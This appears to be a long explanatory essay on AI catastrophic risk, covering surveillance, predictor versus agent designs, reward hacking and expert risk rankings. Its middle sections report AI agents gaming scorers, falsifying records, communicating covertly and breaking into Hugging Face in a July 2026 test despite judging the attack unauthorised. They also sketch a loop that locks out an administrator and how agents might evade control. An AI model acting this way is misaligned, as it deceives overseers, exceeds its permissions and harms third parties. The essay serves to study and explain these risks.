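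A leader could use the same tools to watch generals and ministers, but whoever ran the system would then become a threat to the leader. In 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. East Germany's surveillance did not save its government once its leaders were divided and the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to protect it.

Bad data are another weakness. Frightened people hide their opinions, so a system that learns from their behaviour may wrongly classify them as loyal. The Xinjiang app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to file reports even when they had found nothing. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Xinjiang's capital, protests against COVID-19 restrictions spread to many Chinese cities despite the country's vast camera network. Police later traced some protesters through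 their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

Repression on this scale is also expensive. The researcher Adrian Zenz found that Xinjiang's security spending rose by about 93% in 2017, to 58 billion yuan, or roughly 2,400 yuan per resident. Cost is likely to become a weaker objection as cameras and software get cheaper. Beraja and colleagues also found that Chinese facial recognition companies innovated more after winning police contracts, so repression may not hold back this part of the economy.

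### From national harm to global catastrophe

Feeds are most likely to do global damage by making another disaster worse. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in Science in 2024 that vaccine-sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered Americans' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by about 2.3 percentage points per Facebook user. Suppose that vaccinating 70% of the world in a future pandemic would save 20 million lives. If lives saved are proportional to vaccinations, a 2.3-point fall in vaccination would mean about 660,000 more deaths. In a pandemic ten times as deadly, the figure would be 6.6 million, although people might be less hesitant about a vaccine against a deadlier disease.

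Even the smaller figure would be a terrible loss. The larger one would pass the threshold of one million deaths that Maas and colleagues use for a global catastrophe, but not Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million. The estimate covers all the sceptical posts that people saw, and many would have seen some of them in a chronological feed, so ranking itself could account for far fewer deaths. Nothing in this evidence suggests that ranking could turn a survivable pandemic into human extinction.

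Surveillance can do enormous harm within one country, but a permanent worldwide regime would need much more. If 20 repressive states each had an independent 90% chance of lasting a century, the chance that all of them would last is only 12%. Any free country that survived would also give people elsewhere an alternative. The risk would be higher if one state conquered or controlled the others, or if repressive governments shared their data and helped one another suppress revolts.

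## Can a system that only predicts become dangerous in its own right?

Feeds and surveillance systems do harm through the people who build them or act on their output. Some researchers fear that a more capable AI could become dangerous on its own, by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. One proposed solution is to build systems that only answer questions. A program that estimates the chance of rain has no goal concerning the weather and no means of changing it, and perhaps the same could be true of a program with far more knowledge than any person.

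### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University examined an "oracle AI", which only answers questions. They thought it might be safer than an AI free to act, but still dangerous. Their oracle was a confined superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), and its answers might persuade people to let it out.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his observation that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, yet has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. He called such software a tool. According to *Tools versus agents*, his tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some goal. A tool then reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries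 it out. A system asked to prevent human suffering might find that it could do so by killing everyone or by curing every disease. If the system were a tool, someone reading its report could reject the first plan.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have developed the idea furthest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain its data and uses them to assign probabilities to answers. Its intended uses are to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on safer ways to build more capable AI. It would have to understand agents, including deceptive ones, but it could predict what they do without acting like them.

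Ordinary language models don't fit this design, because they learn to predict what people would write, whether or not it is true. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) warns that their training text contains a lot of fiction and research about AI misbehaving, and that models may pick up the behaviour it describes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose labelling the text to avoid this. If someone writes on a web page that a bridge is safe, the training data would record that they wrote it, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. The system would then treat a story about a robot that refuses to be switched off as evidence about the story's author, not as a pattern to continue. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve, but have no finished algorithm for it.

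### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor could still influence the world through its answers. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail this month. If it announces a low chance, customers stay calm and the true chance is 10%. If it announces a high chance, they withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Either number would be an accurate forecast, but 99% gets a much better Brier score (0.0099 on average, against 0.09, where lower is better) because a bank run makes the outcome easier to predict. If engineers reward the system for its scores after release, training will push it towards forecasts that cause bank runs.

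The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. A system might also manipulate its users into asking easy questions.

Bengio and his co-authors reply that the danger comes from the reward, and they propose removing it. In their 2026 design, engineers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward, rank or select versions by what happened after people used them. The predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing a forecast. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the least harmful. The 2025 proposal also suggests asking what would happen if the system did not exist or had no influence.

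This is a good answer for a single round of training, but a company might find it hard to keep up for years, because it would have to ignore some of its best evidence about which version forecasts well. Even if it did, customers might compare rival forecasters' records and buy from the one whose alarms kept coming true. That pressure is probably weak, since few forecasts can affect events as strongly as this one, but no company's training rules would prevent it.

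A predictor might also acquire a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the chance of this with a formula:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with the same training error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small.

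The case for a small *R* is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 safety questions, and the predictor had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, the plan would pass them all once in 10^40 attempts on average. A hidden goal would make the errors correlated, much as a shared model makes ten banks err together. Bengio and his co-authors answer that nothing in the training would steer the predictor towards such a goal, and that a predictor with one would have to reveal it in its explanations or become less accurate. But they concede that a network could hold information that never appears in its explanations. Their result also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse.

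### A short program that turns a predictor into an agent

Karnofsky's tools and agents differ only in what happens after the calculation, so a short program can turn one into the other. Suppose someone wants a website to stay online and has a system that only estimates probabilities. The program works as follows:

1. It generates a list of possible actions.
2. For each action, it asks the predictor how likely the site is to be online tomorrow if the action is taken.
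3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to a record of what has happened so far.
5. It returns to step 1 with the longer record, and repeats until its time runs out.

The predictor might give 80% for restarting the server, 90% for adding a backup, and 97% for locking out the administrator who plans to take the site down for repairs. The program would then lock out the administrator. The predictor has no goal, and the program is a few lines of code with no understanding, but together they act against the person in charge. With a language model the loop is even simpler, because the program can prompt the model for what a skilled engineer would do next and carry out the answer.

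Scientist AI's defenders would add a guardrail before step 3. The predictor would estimate the chance that the proposed action causes a specified harm, and the program would block the action if that chance was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a check on an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Bengio and his co-authors compare the odds of harm with and without the action. If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the action and 1% with it, the action raises the odds about tenfold, and a rule that allowed at most a threefold increase would block it.

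Limiting the risk of each action isn't enough for an agent that takes thousands of them, because small risks add up, as they do with frequent software updates. *AI Safety* therefore treats the predictor as one part of a larger scheme that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

The guardrail also works only if the people running the system leave it on. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent. A thief or careless customer with a copy could remove the guardrail and keep the loop, so a harmless predictor could still be part of a dangerous system.

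### Why companies and armies want systems that act

Karnofsky argued that people should picture general AI as a tool by default. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* describes two replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, said it wasn't obvious that developers would or should build AI this way. Gwern argued that tools would be less intelligent and efficient than agents, so people would have good reason to turn tools into agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of modelling advanced AI as a single goal-directed agent and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services.

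Gwern's prediction has been more accurate so far. The first popular chatbots mostly answered questions, but their developers soon gave the models tools and long tasks. Customers will often pay more for a repaired program than for advice on repairing it. Armed forces also have an incentive to let systems act without approval, since a mobile missile launcher can drive away before anyone approves a system's recommendation.

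The 2025 Scientist AI proposal accepts that society may build agents anyway, so it offers the predictor as a guardrail. It also suggests limiting agents to narrow subjects, few kinds of action and short plans. Commercial pressure is therefore a reason to doubt that companies will be content with pure predictors, but not much of an argument that pure predictors are unsafe.

### How reinforcement learning creates an agent

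Once a language model has learned to predict text, reinforcement learning trains it on the results of its own actions. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. After enough rounds, the model produces whatever has tended to earn a high score, rather than a forecast of what a person would write.

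Suppose a model is learning to fix faulty programs. At first, 90% of its attempts are honest and succeed 20% of the time, while 10% use a shortcut that always fools the grader. A simplified version of training multiplies each method's share by its success rate after every round, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The shortcut's share rises from 10% to 36%, then 74%, then 93%, because the grader rewards it more often than honest attempts, even though nobody told the model to cheat.

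Reward hacking is a case of goal misspecification, in which the reward doesn't capture what the designers wanted. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

An AI can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a simple video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the training scores could not show which goal the AI had learned.

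Rule-breaking learned in one task can also spread to others. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* describes a test in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model then became more likely to break rules in unfamiliar simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the main model was a research system not meant for public release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

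Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part.

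METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce valid answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their method as well. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results. Early accounts, including Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, had assumed that the agents were after the answers.

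Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced them. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway.

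The grading gave the agents no reason to stop cheating. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. If cheating works 5% of the time and success is worth 1 point, an agent gains 0.05 points on average by trying to cheat. Deducting 0.06 points whenever the grader caught it would remove that gain. But such a penalty would also favour agents that are good at not getting caught, so it would work only if the grader caught nearly all cheating.

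Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents rogue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, because investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may overlook the company's design and management decisions. Plenty of evidence supports this concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the tests. But bad management doesn't make the agents' behaviour any less worrying, since other companies will also make mistakes.

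Other developers have had similar problems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all in tests that the company had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, a model took data from a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, and deleted some of the records. That looks more like mistaken identity than a hidden goal. In December 2025, researchers working on an Alibaba model reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

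Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count depends on what people notice and report, so publicity about the July break-in may have raised it.

### From unauthorised action to a lasting loss of control

A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control for a time, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued. The agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

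The loss of control was temporary. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The agents still depended on computers that OpenAI was running. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests, and it later locked away the main model's weights. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves in this way from a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Several further claims would have to be true for a break-in like the one in July to lead to a permanent loss of control.

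Future agents would need goals that outlast a single test. Bengio and colleagues expect agents to have such goals, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Astral Codex Ten also predicts that training for success will produce a general tendency to acquire useful abilities. Some of the July agents collected access and information for the group, even though this didn't help with their own tasks. Drexler's view of AI as a set of services gives some reason to doubt that lasting goals will develop, since a service that does one limited job doesn't need them. METR did not investigate whether the July agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

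The agents would also have to hide from people for a long time. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But the same technique could mislead people, and METR can't rule out that it missed better examples. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI is more hopeful that isolation, better training, constant monitoring and, if necessary, slower development can keep safeguards ahead of the models.

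Developers would have to fail to correct the problem before agents became too capable to stop. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, fears that they will. He says Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to find one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks AI is extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe and sees openly available models as part of the defence, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack.

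Finally, a system would have to use its control of computers to gain control of things that people can't take back, such as power stations, chip factories and weapons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think this is unlikely, because organisations would want a system to prove itself on less important work before trusting it with much power. The July agents would have failed such a trial. But a system that behaved well until it had power would pass, and a company or army afraid of falling behind might skip the trial. Bengio and colleagues accept that the likelihood of a catastrophe is unknown, but argue that the possible harm is severe enough to justify precautions, including favouring systems that predict over systems that act.

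## How have analysts ranked these dangers?

A government that has to divide its money between nuclear safety, biosecurity and AI needs some idea of which danger is largest, even if the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is unknown. Analysts have tried to compare these dangers by estimating what an attack would cost, polling experts, running forecasting tournaments, writing step-by-step scenarios and compiling official risk reports. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) summarises a review of such methods, which found no perfect one and recommended using several while being open about the limits of each.

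### Drone swarms and nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues compared two military uses of AI by asking whether either could reach their threshold of a million deaths. The first was a swarm of small autonomous drones, each carrying enough explosive to kill one person. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had argued that such swarms could be a cheap weapon of mass destruction. He assumed that each drone would cost $100 and half would succeed, so each casualty would take two drones, or $200. Doubling that to pay for delivery gives $400 per casualty, or $40 million for 100,000 casualties.

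Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically. A US Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. A state that can't get fissile material might still find swarms easier to make than nuclear weapons.

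Maas and colleagues' main objection was the difficulty of producing enough drones. On Aguirre's assumptions, a million casualties would take two million drones. The defence publisher Jane's estimated in 2019 that the whole world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Civilian companies sold about 5 million drones in 2020, so Maas and colleagues accepted that an attack on this scale could become feasible if all the factories making civilian drones switched to weapons. They thought it unlikely in the near term, and doubted that states with nuclear weapons would want to try.

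The war in Ukraine has largely answered the objection about production. Ukraine's government says the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. These small drones cost more than Aguirre assumed, roughly $500 each, and hit their targets less often. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in 2025 that 60% to 80% of them failed to reach their targets. If one in four killed one person, a million deaths would take 4 million drones, fewer than Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, and would cost about $4 billion including delivery.

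But nearly all of these drones have human pilots and a range of a few tens of kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring them close to the victims. In June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia on trucks and attacked several air bases. Moving 4 million drones this way would take about 34,000 such operations. Maas and colleagues' conclusion therefore still looks right, but more because the drones would be hard to deliver and get past defences than because they would be hard to manufacture. The Ukrainian operation also damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, which suggests that a small swarm could be more dangerous as a trigger for nuclear war than as a means of mass killing.

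Maas and colleagues compared the dangers by how many people each could kill, and judged that combining AI with nuclear weapons had much higher catastrophic potential because the weapons already exist. A US war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Some climate modellers think that soot from 100 burning cities and industrial areas could put up to 2 billion people at risk of starvation, although others dispute this. The chapter describes six ways AI could contribute: automating launch or targeting decisions, rushing the people who decide, failing in systems connected to the nuclear forces, corrupting the information leaders rely on, helping hackers attack nuclear command, and weakening states' confidence in their second-strike capability. It gives no probability for any of them.

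### One person's numbers

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest single risk he listed was AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 because he thought humanity would probably survive and recover from one. He put all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000.

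Ord estimated the effect of great-power war separately. He thought the total risk would fall by about a tenth if the great powers were certain not to fight in that time. That is a drop of more than one and a half percentage points, over sixteen times his figure for nuclear war. His list of direct causes, taken alone, therefore greatly understates how much war contributes to the risk he estimated.

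Ord described his figures as rough and said they might be wrong by a factor of three. Some other estimates differ from his by much more than that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The eleven estimates have a median of 20% and a mean of 41%, using midpoints for those given as ranges. Neither number is much use as an average of expert opinion, because people are included in such lists for being famous for their views on the subject.

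### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts avoids that problem by writing to everyone who has published at leading AI conferences. It has done so four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses.

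One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares the 2023 round with a later survey of its own, reports that the median in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

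The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely any AI advance was to cause extinction or severe loss of power, and others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Wording affects forecast dates too. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that such dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

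Only about 10% of those invited replied. If 51% of those who replied would put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of those who didn't reply would, the true share among all the invited researchers would be about 23%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differ that much. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the method. Portfolio says that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

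The survey also ranked concerns about the next thirty years. AI that makes false information easier to spread came first, with 83% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 77%. Between 69% and 72% said the same of authoritarian control, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This ranking doesn't contradict the 10% figure, because a person can worry more about a near-certain harm than about a much worse but unlikely one.

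Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Most thought the main danger was how people would use AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample was probably not random, and even if it were, the share among all AI researchers could be anywhere from about 22% to 39%.

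For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had probably happened. They got 75 replies. The options included takeover by a superintelligence, a gradual takeover by many systems, a society that pursues badly chosen measures of success, war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. No option dominated, the researchers disagreed a great deal, and most had little confidence in their own figures.

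### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that gave participants more time and discussion than a survey usually does. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent months making forecasts, exchanging arguments in teams and revising their numbers. The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

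| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through an engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts' estimates were higher for AI in both cases, but the AI figures in the last column come from AI experts and the nuclear figures from nuclear experts, so no single group of specialists produced that ranking.

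Months of argument did little to bring the two sides together, so in 2023 the Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the Institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which could include a severe and lasting fall in human wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI could become powerful enough to do such harm.

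The Institute also studied individual dangers. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), it asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. For a 2025 study of biological risk, it asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median was 0.3%. They thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and would fall back to about 0.4% with strong safeguards, including compulsory DNA screening.

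Most of those experts expected models to pass that test only after 2030, but an existing model soon passed it. Taken literally, the study therefore implies that the yearly risk had already increased fivefold. But the experts answered before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial with novices, which gave some reason to lower such estimates.

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions can be harder to interpret than they look. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that this misreported the question, because experts had been asked to predict what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario gives the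 same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. The Institute corrected the announcement's wording.

In spring 2026 the panel considered AI's overall impact on humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One question was about the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg's writers called the Institute's polling the best attempt they knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. They concluded that it probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

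### Scenarios and pathways

To decide where to intervene, people need to know how a danger unfolds as well as how probable it is. Chin maps six AI dangers as chains of events: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. Each chain starts with a hazard, such as a model that can help to design a pathogen, and runs through an event, such as someone releasing the pathogen, to the consequences. Chin also classifies each danger by features such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it involves one AI or many. The classification helps to match dangers with remedies, but Chin doesn't rank the dangers or quantify any step in the chains, whereas Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quantify steps in their fault tree for accidental nuclear war.

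In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND used scenarios to test whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not construct a case in which it conclusively would, but they could not rule it out. They thought even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, so the AI would have to hunt down the survivors or keep them from recovering. It would also need to intend extinction, control important physical systems, deceive people for a long time, and keep itself running without them.

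Meeting all of those requirements would be difficult, which is one reason to treat extinction as much less likely than a catastrophe with survivors. That difficulty is weaker evidence against a permanent loss of control, because an AI could keep power over people without killing them all.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenarios with the methods insurers use for rare disasters. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Under the proposal, one team would write equally detailed AI scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. The teams would be separate so that the people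 who write a vivid scenario don't also judge how likely it is.

In the simplest version of their model, the total loss over a period *t* is:

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

N(*t*) is the number of disasters in the period, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. The average yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss per disaster. For example, a disaster that costs $2 trillion and happens once every 200 years on average adds $10 billion to the average yearly loss.

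The sum includes only disasters that someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who relies on history alone gives the last two kinds a probability of zero. Adding scenarios reduces this error, but the underwriters still have no claims data for events that have never happened, so their figures for AI would be expert judgement.

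### Official assessments

Governments and international bodies mostly avoid estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2022, the US Congress required a study of global catastrophic risks, which RAND carried out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. RAND concluded that the last four were growing or could grow over the next decade. It gave no single probability for AI and treated it largely as something that could make the other dangers worse.

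Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, written for the United Nations disaster-risk office. They used a literature review and 254 expert responses to identify which of 302 officially listed hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They found ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, international armed conflict and infrastructure disruption. The official list didn't seem to include AI, so it could not have been among the ten. Stauffer and colleagues added AI separately, along with climate change, as a process that could create or amplify other hazards.

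The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It reviews the evidence for each but does not rank them by probability. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks risks by severity, as rated by more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and elsewhere. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two rankings. Misinformation came second over two years and fourth over ten. The experts have very different kinds of expertise, and many of the risks they rated, such as an economic downturn, fall far short of a global catastrophe.

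Garcia (2026) calls the integration of AI into nuclear command the gravest risk of military AI. Her assessment appears in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that reports on the largest threats to humanity. She gives no probability, and her reasons are mostly those other analysts give: false alarms, hacking, weaker second-strike capability and less time to decide.

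### The figures together

| Source | Date | Who or what | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (historical) | 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3%, nuclear war 0.1% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (historical) | 2021 | 75 AI-risk researchers | How AI would have caused an existential catastrophe | No route dominated |
| Maas and colleagues (historical) | 2022 | Reasoning from scale and cost | Could military AI kill a million people? | Nuclear routes well ahead of swarms |
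| Forecasting tournament (historical) | 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Death of 10% of humanity by 2100 | AI 2.1% and 12%, nuclear 4% and 8% |
| Sceptics and worriers (historical) | 2023 | 11 people on each side | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Stauffer and colleagues (historical) | 2023 | 254 expert responses, literature | Which of 302 hazards could escalate globally? | Ten, with AI added as an amplifier |
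| RAND risk assessment (historical) | 2024 | Review of research | State of six global risks | Four growing or likely to, including AI |
| Nuclear forecasts (historical) | 2024 | 110 experts, 41 superforecasters | Over 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 | 5% and 1% |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | Median 10%, mean 18% |
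| Biology forecasts | 2025 | 46 experts, 22 forecasters | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Experts: 0.3% a year, 1.5% with very capable models |
| RAND extinction study | 2025 | Scenario analysis | Could AI kill everyone? | Very hard, not ruled out |
| World Economic Forum | 2026 | Over 1,300 experts | Severity over 2 and 10 years | AI 30th, then 5th |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 2026 | Over 100 experts | State of the evidence | No probabilities |
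| Garcia | 2026 | Expert essay | Dangers of military AI | Nuclear command gravest |

*"Historical" marks results from before December 2024. Where there are two figures, they follow the order of the groups in the third column, except in the tournament row, where each pair gives superforecasters first and experts second.*

### Why the rankings differ

Much of the difference between rankings comes from the number of deaths used as the threshold. Nuclear war ranks high when the question is about 10 million deaths, and far lower when it is about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction was about 2% of their median for nuclear catastrophe. For AI, the ratio was about 18%. They evidently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Ord, who ranks AI far above nuclear war, and Maas and colleagues, who worry most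 about nuclear weapons, can therefore both be right.

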